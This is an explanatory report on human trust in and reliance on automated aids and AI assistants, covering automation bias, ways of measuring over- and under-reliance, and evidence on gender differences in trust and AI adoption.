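# Individual differences in trust and use of automated aids: gender, prior computer experience and user vulnerability

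## Automated aids, trust and reliance

An automated aid is a system that gives a person advice, an alert or a proposed action, which the person can accept or reject. Examples include software that interprets electrocardiograms (heart traces), cockpit warnings, prescribing alerts and AI assistants. People given the same aid do not all use it in the same way. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) describes an experiment by Southern in which 56 residents (hospital doctors still in training) read an electrocardiogram that came with a wrong computer interpretation. Seventeen of them recommended urgent revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, and the other 39 did not.

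Some of the 17 might have erred without the computer. Of 49 residents who did not see the wrong interpretation, 5 (about 10%) recommended the same procedure, compared with 30% of those who saw it. The wrong advice therefore added roughly 20 percentage points, but this difference does not explain why it swayed some residents and not others. A hospital that installs such software would like to know in advance whom wrong advice is likely to sway. It might consider predictors such as gender, prior experience with computers and AI, and the user's vulnerability, but using any of them requires defining "trust" and "reliance" carefully.

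### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Researchers have used the word "trust" for a belief, an intention and a behaviour. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See sorted these uses with Ajzen and Fishbein's framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour where circumstances allow. For Lee and See, trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output, whatever the person reports feeling about it.

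People tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, but other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload also matters, as does self-confidence, since someone who trusts the aid may trust their own judgement more.

People can also rely on something without trusting it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, give the example of an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. A lack of alternatives can have the same effect. A benefits clerk whose employer questions every departure from the software's recommendations may follow all of them while believing few, and the clerk's usage log would look the same as that of someone who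 fully trusted the software.

People can be slow to change how much they rely on automation. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could operate each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and one subsystem failed from time to time. Muir had earlier theorised that trust would drop quickly after a failure and recover slowly, so participants would be expected to switch between manual and automatic control, but they rarely did. Some favoured manual control and others automation, and most kept to their choice within a session even after failures.

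Trust in an automated aid can be too high as well as too low. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They use the term resolution for how precisely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. A user who trusts an aid that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, and their trust will be badly calibrated for at least one of the two.

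### Over-reliance and under-reliance

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the standard terms "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene as a malfunctioning automated navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefits. Because "misuse" now suggests bad intent, which neither case involved, this report will from here on use "over-reliance" for following an aid when it is wrong and "under-reliance" for rejecting it when it is right.

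Parasuraman and Riley attribute much under-reliance to false alarms. When faults are rare, even an accurate alarm can be false most of the time it sounds. Suppose a fault occurs in one case out of 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of healthy cases. In 1,000 cases, it will sound about once for a real fault and about ten times falsely. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm because it is usually false will also ignore it when the fault is real.

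Over-reliance can be reasonable in a similar way. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, while a user working alone is right in 70 and cannot tell which of the aid's answers are wrong. Always following the aid produces 10 errors instead of 30. Each of those 10 is an instance of over-reliance, but always following the aid is still the user's best policy. Dzindolet and colleagues therefore reserve "misuse" for situations in which ignoring the aid would have produced a better result. Over-reliance in individual cases is easier to observe, but how often users follow wrong advice is hard to interpret without knowing how often they reject right advice.

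People can make either error on the same task. Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, each for three quarters of a second, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. In one experiment, a "contrast detector" indicated whether a soldier was present before the student answered. The students' probability of error was .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right. This tendency to over-rely on the detector held whether its accuracy was 60%, 75% or 90%.

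In other experiments the students answered first and then saw the detector's answer. At the end they chose whether their reward would depend on their own answers or the detector's. The reward was 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Of the students who had learned that the detector far outperformed them, 81% still chose their own answers. In one of these experiments, nearly a quarter of the participants explained that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

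The comparison is indirect, as Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge, because one experiment counted errors slide by slide and the others recorded a single choice at the end. Still, it suggests that one test is not enough to classify people as over-reliers or under-reliers. The order in which a person sees the evidence and the advice may matter as much as any characteristic of the person. But order does not explain everything, since 19% of the students with the same feedback chose the detector.

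### Automation bias and its two forms

Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own checking. Mosier and Skitka, who coined the term in 1996, described automated cues as a mental short cut, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, gives a fuller definition by Mosier and colleagues that includes both commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

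The residents who acted on the wrong heart reading made commission errors. A resident who took no action because the software had labelled a dangerous trace as normal would have made an omission error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies the same distinction to therapists, who may follow an AI system's suggestion even when it conflicts with their own clinical information, or may fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

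The experiment in *Automation* gave participants the same events on the same tasks, with and without an automated decision aid, to test whether the aid caused omission errors or inattentive people would have missed the problems anyway. *Automation* attributed the errors to the presence of the aid and not to a general tendency towards complacency. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail.

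The balance between omission and commission errors varies by setting. Goddard cites an aviation study by Mosier and colleagues that found omission errors at 55% and no commission errors, and two studies by Skitka and colleagues in which commission errors were more common. An evaluation that tests users only with wrong recommendations, and never with missing alerts, could therefore fail to detect that users miss half of what the aid misses. Expertise does not fully prevent automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found it in both naive and expert participants.

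Most of this work predates language models, but *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians working with one showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning. Fluent, assured prose might cause more bias than a bare alert by conveying more confidence than the output deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes this as plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

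### How often wrong advice misleads people

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies. The best-known finding from this work is that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. According to Goddard's thesis, this figure pools only four healthcare studies that were similar enough to combine, three on reading electrocardiograms and one on nurses checking medication orders. Participants made errors on 231 of 427 occasions (54%) when the computer output was wrong, and on 172 of 407 (42%) without the aid. The pooled risk ratio is 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

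In absolute terms, that is about 12 extra wrong decisions for every 100 times the aid errs. The participants already found these cases hard, so the percentage might be quite different for easy ones. All the aids were text-based and non-interruptive, and the calculation covers only commission errors.

Another difficulty, Goddard points out, is that someone who gives the same wrong answer as the aid may have held that answer all along. A cleaner measure is the share of cases in which a person switches from a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the system. In four studies that recorded this, the share ranged from 6% to 11%. One of them, by Westbrook, found that correct answers rose from 29% before clinicians used the system to 50% afterwards, although 7% of cases moved from right to wrong.

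Much larger effects are possible. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had simulated the AI, so these figures measure responses to advice labelled as AI rather than performance with a deployed product. Neither group was uniform, since inexperienced readers still got about a fifth of these ratings right and very experienced readers got more than half wrong.

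### Three layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed 127 experimental studies from 101 papers and arranged the findings in three layers, all of which include user characteristics.

| Layer of trust | What it reflects | User characteristics that belong to it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | An enduring tendency to trust automation | Gender, age, culture, personality |
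| Situational | The setting, and the person's state and skills in it | Self-confidence, mood, attention, task expertise |
| Learned | What the person knows of this aid and similar systems | Experience with computers, with AI and with the aid itself |

"Experience" thus falls into two layers. Twenty years of reading mammograms is task expertise, which belongs to the situational layer, while twenty years of using computers belongs to the learned layer. A study that records only "years of experience" may have measured either kind.

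Mayer and colleagues argue that a person's general propensity to trust affects trust before any information about the other party is available. Lee and See add that this propensity has the most influence in ambiguous situations and less as the relationship progresses. If gender or age affects trust through this propensity, the difference in trust should be largest when people first use an aid and should shrink with use. A single laboratory session with an unfamiliar system would then overstate the difference among staff who have worked with that system for a year.

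A factor's inclusion in the table does not prove that it has an effect, however. Women and men in a sample may differ in how much they have used computers, and an apparent gender difference would then come from the learned layer. A trusting disposition also does not necessarily lead to over-reliance. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system they are using. *Trust in AI Revisited* describes the frameworks that researchers have carried over from older automation to AI as largely theoretical and insufficiently validated.

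### Two meanings of vulnerability

Anyone who trusts is vulnerable in one sense, because vulnerability is part of the definition of trust. For Mayer and colleagues, people who trust are willing to be vulnerable to what someone else does, because they expect that person to do something that matters to them. By vulnerable, they mean having something important to lose. Their definition was meant for parties that people perceive as acting with volition, but Lee and See kept vulnerability when they extended trust to machines. A senior cardiologist who acts on a computer reading without checking it is vulnerable in this sense, and so is a pilot using autopilot.

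In discussions of consumer protection, medicine or child safety, "vulnerability" usually has a narrower meaning. It refers to a lasting or temporary condition of the user that makes harm from relying on an aid more likely or more serious. A condition can increase the likelihood of harm without increasing its seriousness, or the reverse. A person with poor reading skills may miss the caveat under medical advice and so be more likely to follow it when it is wrong. A patient with failing kidneys may be no more likely than anyone else to follow a wrong dosing suggestion, but will suffer more from it.

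From here on, "user vulnerability" means the condition that puts some users at greater risk, not the exposure that comes with every act of trust. Users can be vulnerable in this sense without trusting the aid. Someone with no access to a doctor may doubt a chatbot's medical advice but rely on it because they have no alternative. The condition can also be brief. A nurse, for example, may be vulnerable at the end of a night shift but not after a day's rest.

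## Measuring how far a person relies on an aid

Reliance is behaviour, so an evaluator measures it by giving people the aid's advice and recording what they do with it. The evaluator must know the right answer to every case, and the aid must be wrong on some. If all the advice were right, a person who checked every case and a person who accepted all the advice without reading it could have identical records.

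### Recording answers before and after the advice

Where the task allows it, the procedure runs in this order:

1. Show the case without the advice and record the person's own answer.
2. Show the aid's advice.
3. Record the person's final answer.
4. Repeat this over a set of cases that includes some on which the aid is wrong, without revealing which ones.

Researchers call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and the aid as advisor. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice. In 20 of them, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Four showed the advice together with the case, and some of these used both designs.

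Asking people for an answer before they see the advice lets an evaluator tell whether the advice changed their answer or they already agreed with it. But the soldier-spotting experiments suggested that asking for this first answer can affect what people do next. An evaluator who wants to predict behaviour at work may therefore need to present the case and the advice in the order staff see them there, even if that means not collecting a first answer.

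Some aids, such as collision warnings, leave people no time to answer before the advice appears. The evaluator can instead give the same cases to a similar group without the aid, as Southern did with the residents and the electrocardiogram. Comparing the groups shows how much the advice changed answers on average, and can show this separately for experienced and inexperienced staff, but not which individuals it swayed.

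The number of wrong cases is a compromise. A few errors give little information about any one person, but many errors make the aid less accurate than the one people will use in practice, and people may learn to distrust it. In live work, an employer can plant known mistakes (seeded errors) among the aid's real outputs.

### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Each case ends in one of four ways:

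| | The aid is right | The aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice (over-reliance) |
| **The person rejects it** | Rejects right advice (under-reliance) | Rejects wrong advice |

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use other names for the same outcomes. They call following right advice "correct adherence", following wrong advice "detrimental adherence", rejecting right advice "detrimental overriding", and rejecting wrong advice "corrective overriding".

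Two rates follow from the table:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice given
- Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice given

Each rate has its own denominator, so a person can score high or low on one regardless of their score on the other. In an invented example, three users each judge the same 100 cases, and the aid is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Every case has two possible answers, so a user who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

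| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 80 | 76 | 60 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Over-reliance rate | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| Final answers correct | 80% | 88% | 78% |

A and C have almost the same score for opposite reasons. All 20 of A's errors come from following wrong advice. C makes 2 errors that way and 20 by rejecting right advice. A manager who saw only the scores might send both on the same training course. If the course warned that the aid makes mistakes, it could help A and make C worse.

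Accuracy is also a poor guide to why people improve. Mishra and colleagues point out that a human-AI team can become more accurate because the person accepts right advice more often or because the person gets better at telling right advice from wrong. In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI system that drew on photographs and written specifications. Some participants could see what each source suggested on its own. When the two sources agreed, seeing this made participants follow the advice more, although the system was right 75% of the time whether the sources agreed or not. Participants became more willing to accept advice but no better at spotting errors.

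The same distinction applies to B and C. B scores ten points higher, but this does not mean that B is the better judge of advice. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology, separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to give one of the two answers. Its usual measure of ability is

*d′* = *z*(share of right advice followed) − *z*(share of wrong advice followed),

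where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. B follows 95% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, which gives a *d′* of about 1.90. C follows 75% and 10%, which gives about 1.96. The two are about equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but C needs more convincing. This caution is expensive with an aid that is right on 80 cases out of 100. If the aid were right on only 50 and both users kept the same rates, C would score 82.5% and B 77.5%.

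These rates are also imprecise, because each person received only 20 pieces of wrong advice. B followed 8 of them, a rate of 40% with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 61%. C's rate of 10% has an interval from about 3% to 30%. Twenty cases are enough to show that A and C differ, but they leave some doubt about whether B and C differ in over-reliance. Comparing groups is easier, because many people's errors can be pooled.

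### When the person already agreed with the aid

The over-reliance rate counts every case in which a person's final answer matches wrong advice, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. Users who rely on the aid equally can therefore have different rates.

Suppose a novice who is right half the time and an expert who is right 90% of the time both ignore the aid. If the aid is wrong on 20 two-choice cases, the novice's answers will match the wrong advice on about 10 of them and the expert's on about 2. The novice's over-reliance rate is then 50% and the expert's is 10%, although neither relied on the aid.

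Recording the first answer solves much of this problem, because the evaluator can look only at cases in which the person and the aid initially disagreed. Raees and Papangelis describe two rates of this kind, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the aid was right, the share in which the person switched to the aid's answer.
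- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was first right and the aid was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

These rates come closer to measuring the influence of the advice, but they discard cases in which the person and the aid made the same mistake. The aid can also do harm in these cases by reassuring someone who might otherwise have looked again. The rates are also unstable for skilled users, who make few initial mistakes, so there are few cases for calculating relative AI reliance.

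A simpler measure is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the aid's answer. It does not distinguish helpful switches from harmful ones. The agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the aid's, has the same weakness and also counts cases where the person already agreed with the aid.

### Weight of advice for numerical judgements

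When the answer is a number, such as a price or a dose, people often move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a buyer values a car at $8,000, an aid suggests $10,000 and the buyer settles on $9,500. The buyer has moved $1,500 of the $2,000 between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it entirely. (The appendix of the review by Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down, and anyone copying the formula from there should reverse it.)

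Weight of advice does not show whether the person was right to move toward the aid's estimate. If the car was worth $8,200, the buyer in the example would have done better to ignore the aid. To detect over-reliance, the evaluator must calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice, or compare the errors in the first and final estimates.

An average weight can also hide differences in how people use advice. A person who always moves halfway toward the advice has an average weight of 0.5, and so does a person who ignores the advice half the time and adopts it fully the other half. The average doesn't show whether the second person is good or bad at choosing when to adopt the advice.

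The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. A small difference between the two can also produce a misleadingly large weight. If the buyer's first estimate is $9,900, the advice is $10,000 and the final estimate is $10,100, the weight is 2, although the buyer has barely changed their mind. An evaluator should decide how to treat such cases before collecting data. Dropping them removes more data from people whose first estimates are close to the advice, and if the aid is good, these people may be its most skilled users.

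Weight of advice and the four outcomes don't fit long written answers well, because an AI assistant's reply may be right in most respects and wrong in one that matters. Raees and Papangelis found that most research on these measures used classification tasks with fixed right answers, and that researchers had done very little work on measures for generative AI. Researchers can ask questions whose answers contain a few checkable claims and score each claim separately.

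### Comparing reliance with the best available strategy

A person's accuracy can rise when an aid improves, even as they fall further short of the accuracy they would get by always following it. Suppose someone working alone is right on 70% of two-choice cases, and the aid's errors are unrelated to theirs. Whenever they disagree with the aid, they toss a coin to decide whether to follow it. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, they will score 75%, 5 points less than if they had always followed it. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, they will score 82.5%, but the shortfall grows to 12.5 points.

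*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment that found this kind of widening gap. In it, 127 participants performed a signal-detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. The aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between participants. The researchers compared aided performance with what an optimal strategy would achieve, a stricter standard than whether the aid helped.

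Participants always fell short of the optimum, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Following the aid would have helped them most in these two conditions. The researchers attribute this to participants failing to depend on the aid more as it improved or as the task became more demanding, and they describe the loss of accuracy as substantial.

The experiment varied the aid and the task rather than the kind of user, but it implies that two groups of users can differ in how efficiently they use an aid simply because their aids or the difficulty of their cases differ. A fair comparison gives both groups the same aid and cases, and accounts for how well each group performs without the aid.

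### Why a trust questionnaire cannot stand in for behaviour

A questionnaire takes much less work than a set of scored cases. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 measured behaviour and also collected self-reports on things such as trust, confidence and mental effort. If these answers predicted reliance well, an organisation could screen its staff with a questionnaire.

Hass (2019), in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, tested reliance on automation with 244 students and 100 photographs of skin, 48 of which showed cancer. For each photograph, the students chose either to judge it themselves or to let the automation decide, and then saw the correct answer. The automation was right on 60 photographs, about as many as unaided students had judged correctly in an earlier study using the same photographs. Hass matched the two so that neither choice would be obviously better.

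The students also completed scales covering personality, general self-efficacy, desire for control, risk-taking and locus of control (how far people believe that they, rather than chance or powerful others, control what happens to them). These characteristics explained between 2% and 9% of the variation in trust attitudes, depending on the trust scale. None correlated significantly with how often the students used the automation, and the largest correlation was −.09, for neuroticism. The sample of 244 students was probably large enough to detect a strong link, but could easily have missed a weak one.

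The trust scales themselves were not much better at predicting use:

| Measure of trust | Correlation with use of the automation |
|---|---|
| Widely used checklist on trust in automation | .06 |
| Trust in this automation, after five practice trials | .14 |
| Trust items from a questionnaire on complacency | .16 |
| Trust in this automation, after the whole task | .62 |

Trust before the task had a correlation of .14 with use, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation in use. Trust measured after the task had a much higher correlation, but it cannot be used to predict who will use an aid. Students who had handed over many photographs may have come to trust the automation more, or may have given answers consistent with what they had just done. Average trust also fell during the task, from 21.9 to 18.0 on a scale from 6 to 30, as students worked with automation that was wrong on 40 photographs.

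In this experiment, using the automation meant handing it the decision before seeing its answer. Handing over a decision, like asking for advice, differs from following advice that is already on the screen. Students who handed over a photograph could not reject a wrong answer, so the results do not show which of them would have spotted one.

Without first answers from the students, it is also hard to judge whether they used the automation too little. They used it on a little over a third of the photographs, which Hass considers too low because students in the earlier study had been right less than 60% of the time on 56 of the 100 photographs, making the automation the better choice for those. However, the students in the main experiment were right on 67% of the photographs they kept. They may have kept the easy ones, or they may have been better than the automation on all the photographs.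 The experiment cannot show which, because the students gave no answers of their own for the photographs they handed over.

### Using an aid and monitoring it

Even a good measure of how often people use an aid leaves out what they do once it is running. Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, treated using the aid and what people do while it runs as two separate decisions. In the experiment, 253 students searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives for 20 minutes. An automatic weapons detector took five seconds to scan a bag and was right 85% of the time for some students and 65% for others. Students gained 100 points for finding a weapon, lost 100 for missing one and lost 10 for every minute they took.

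Drzakowski measured use as the share of bags a student screened with the detector, and monitoring as the share of the detector's wrong recommendations the student overruled. Monitoring is therefore 100% minus the over-reliance rate.

So few students chose to use the detector that Drzakowski had to change the design and make it run automatically on every bag for about half the sample. The analysis of use therefore covers 129 students who could choose whether to use the detector, and the analysis of monitoring covers 124 for whom it always ran.

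Trust before the task predicted use (standardised coefficient .32) but did not significantly predict monitoring (−.15). Trust after the task was related to both use (.39) and monitoring (−.36). Students who ended the task with more trust in the detector had overruled fewer of its errors. The coefficients for monitoring are negative, although the thesis's abstract describes the effects of trust on both use and monitoring as positive.

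Conscientiousness and extraversion predicted neither use nor monitoring. Drzakowski had expected conscientious students to monitor the detector more carefully, and suggests that 20 minutes may have been too short for the difference to appear. The $50 prize for the best score in each group may also have made everyone careful.

Initial trust may still affect monitoring. Its coefficient of −.15 has the same sign as the later one, and a larger sample might have confirmed the effect. The two sets of data came from different students, so the experiment cannot show whether people who readily use an aid are the same people who fail to check it. Overruling the aid is also an imperfect measure of checking, because a student who examined a bag closely but missed the knife was recorded the same way as one who did not look.

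What an organisation should measure depends on whether the aid is optional. Many aids, such as prescribing alerts, run whether or not the user wants them. Everyone then has the same level of use, and users differ only in how they respond to the output. If an aid is optional, an evaluator needs to measure both use and response, because a person who never switches it on cannot follow its errors and may seem excellent at catching them.

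### Why studies of user differences are hard to compare

Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments in their review by how each defined appropriate reliance. Ten took a "traditional" view, which considers only the advice and the final answer. Ten took an "appropriateness" view, which considers cases of initial disagreement. Two took a "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. The three views give different names to the same behaviour:

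| First answer → advice → final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right → right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right → wrong → wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong → wrong → wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right → right → right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

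A person who corrects a mistake by taking good advice thus shows appropriate reliance in one study and a form of over-reliance in another.

Different ways of calculating over-reliance can give very different rates for the same person. Suppose that User B from the earlier example answered each case once before seeing the advice. On the 20 cases with wrong advice, B's first answer was right on 14 and wrong on 6. B then switched to a wrong answer on 2 of the 14 and stayed wrong on the 6, which makes the 8 errors in the table. Dividing all 8 errors by the 20 cases gives an over-reliance rate of 40%. Dividing only the 2 harmful switches by the 14 cases where B could have made one gives 14%.

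The review's appendix gives a third formula, which divides harmful switches by all cases of initial disagreement. If B had also initially disagreed with the aid on 22 of the cases in which it was right, there would be 36 initial disagreements in total, and the rate would be 6%. B's behaviour is the same in all three calculations.

The review discusses comparing studies in general, but comparison is harder for studies of user differences. Suppose one study finds that novices over-rely on an aid more than experts do, and another finds no difference. The two samples may have behaved differently, or perhaps only the first study counted mistakes that novices would have made without the aid as over-reliance.

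Studies also differ in which error they measure. Thirteen of the 22 experiments measured over-reliance under that name, and only eight measured under-reliance. A study that measures only over-reliance would rate User C above User B without showing that C rejected a quarter of the right advice. A group of users who seem sensibly sceptical may be losing most of the aid's benefit.

The choice of participants also limits comparison. Twenty of the experiments used laypeople or crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay), and many gave them tasks unrelated to their expertise. Most also measured reliance in a single encounter, so they offer little evidence on whether a difference between users would persist after months of using the same aid.

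A study can avoid much of the confusion over definitions by reporting, for each user group, the number of cases in each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need and check whether a reported difference between groups depends on the formula.

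## Testing whether gender predicts aid use

Researchers can record gender with one question, so they can add it to almost any study of automated aids. Findings on gender often disagree, partly because the studies measure different outcomes. Some measure how much people trust an aid, and others measure whether people would use it. Fewer record whether people ask the aid for advice or whether they follow it. A gender difference in one of these outcomes may not appear in another.

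### Stated trust

In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) showed 200 online participants a two-minute video of a robot guarding a secure building. The robot checked the badges of two men and let them in, but refused a third. He looked confused and tried to scan his badge again, and the robot then fired a bright strobe light at him. The researchers designed the scene to leave viewers unsure whether the man or the robot was at fault.

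Participants then rated statements such as "I would rely on the robot without hesitation". Women's trust scores averaged 3.89 and men's 3.39, a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. Gallimore and colleagues report an effect size of *r* = .16, so gender accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in trust. Women also rated the robot as more capable (*r* = .14) and more benevolent (*r* = .15), but ratings of its integrity did not differ significantly.

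The participants watched the robot on video and did not have to depend on it. The robot had a male voice, and all three visitors were men. Gallimore and colleagues suggest that seeing a man hit by the strobe may have made the risk more vivid to male viewers and so lowered their trust. If so, the gender difference might shrink or reverse in a video with female visitors.

*Trusting the Machine*, a 2025 study of 114 students, found no significant gender difference in the propensity to trust AI. Students who scored higher on conscientiousness or neuroticism were less inclined to trust it. The gender result does not contradict the robot study, because the student sample was small. If half the students were women, it gave about a 45% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Gallimore and colleagues found. The student study also measured a general tendency to trust AI, whereas the robot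 study measured trust in one machine that participants had just watched.

By contrast, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that men saw less risk than women in driverless cars, AI medical diagnosis and AI in general. If people who see less risk also trust more, men would trust these systems more than women do. But perceived risk and trust are different attitudes, and riding in a driverless car is different from watching a machine guard a door.

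Attitudes and behaviour can diverge even within one experiment. Gallimore and colleagues describe a study by Ghazali and colleagues in which men reported more trusting beliefs about a robot adviser than women did, but women more often asked the robot to choose for them. The difference in requests was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Still, a researcher using only the questionnaire would have predicted that men would rely on the robot more.

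### Willingness to adopt

There is far more evidence on adoption, mostly because surveys of generative AI use are large and frequent. In *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) combined 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people and described the gender gap in use as nearly universal. They found that the gap remained when women and men had equal access, so lack of access alone cannot explain it.

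A 2026 update by Cranney, Delecourt and Koning draws on 76 sources from more than 100 countries. According to Poets&Quants (2026), a business-school news site, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women in these data used generative AI, so men were 22% more likely to use it. The gap had narrowed, but since early 2025 it had stayed at around 16%.

In the United States, the gap has narrowed further. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed adults in February 2026 and found that similar shares of men and women used AI chatbots, whereas men had been 11 percentage points ahead two years earlier. In the UK, *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) found that the gap in frequent use widened for personal purposes but narrowed for work between 2023 and 2024.

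| Measure of use | Men | Women | Gap in points | Men's rate ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, pooled surveys | 47.8% | 39.3% | 8.5 | 1.22 |
| US, any chatbot use, 2024 | 39% | 28% | 11 | 1.39 |
| US, any chatbot use, 2026 | 50% | 47% | 3 | 1.06 |
| UK, frequent personal use, 2023 | 14.3% | 9.7% | 4.6 | 1.47 |
| UK, frequent personal use, 2024 | 20.4% | 14.7% | 5.7 | 1.39 |
| UK, frequent work use, 2023 | 11.5% | 8.0% | 3.5 | 1.44 |
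| UK, frequent work use, 2024 | 15.2% | 13.0% | 2.2 | 1.17 |

The UK figures for personal use show that whether a gap is reported as widening or narrowing can depend on how it is measured. The gap grew by about one percentage point, but men went from 47% to 39% more likely than women to be frequent users. When use is rising quickly in both groups, the difference in points can grow while the ratio shrinks.

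OpenAI's own records also show a change in the gender balance of ChatGPT users. In the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, as many as 80% of its users were male, according to an OpenAI estimate in Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025). Among users whose names OpenAI could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. By mid-2026, users with typically feminine names accounted for most usage worldwide, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), although typically masculine names still dominated in countries such as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali. These figures cover only consumer accounts for one product and leave out people whose names OpenAI could not classify.

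In the Pew survey, men and women were equally likely to use ChatGPT (44% of each), but more men than women used Google's Gemini (29% vs. 20%) and Microsoft's Copilot (22% vs. 13%). An employer that introduces Copilot may therefore find that male staff are more familiar with it than female staff, even if both use ChatGPT equally.

Differences in occupation explain little of the gender gap in the use of generative AI at work in Europe. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found a gap of 4.1 percentage points across 35 countries. Adjusting for education, work experience, computer use, occupation, industry and other job characteristics only reduced it to 4.0 points. The paper raises the possibility that women adopted the technology later and will catch up, and cites a study that found much smaller differences by late 2025.

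Attitudes to risk may explain some of the gap. Reports that women see AI as riskier than men do come mainly from *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence*, a *PNAS Nexus* paper by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*, the researchers surveyed 3,049 people in the United States and Canada. They measured risk aversion by asking whether people would prefer a certain $1,000 or a 50% chance of $2,000, and estimated exposure to AI-related risks from education and occupation. They concluded that women saw AI as riskier mainly because they were more risk-averse and more exposed to those risks.

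On a ten-point scale of whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to NDTV. The difference was modest, about 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation was around 2.5 points, which is plausible for such a scale.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which participants read about a company adopting generative AI, with varying odds that the change would benefit its workforce. As the odds fell, women's support dropped more sharply than men's. Northeastern University (2026), where Magistro works, describes women as more sceptical only when the economic outcome was uncertain. The gender difference depended on what people knew about the consequences. Participants were also judging a company's decision to adopt AI, and someone who opposes that decision may still follow the system's advice once it is in place.

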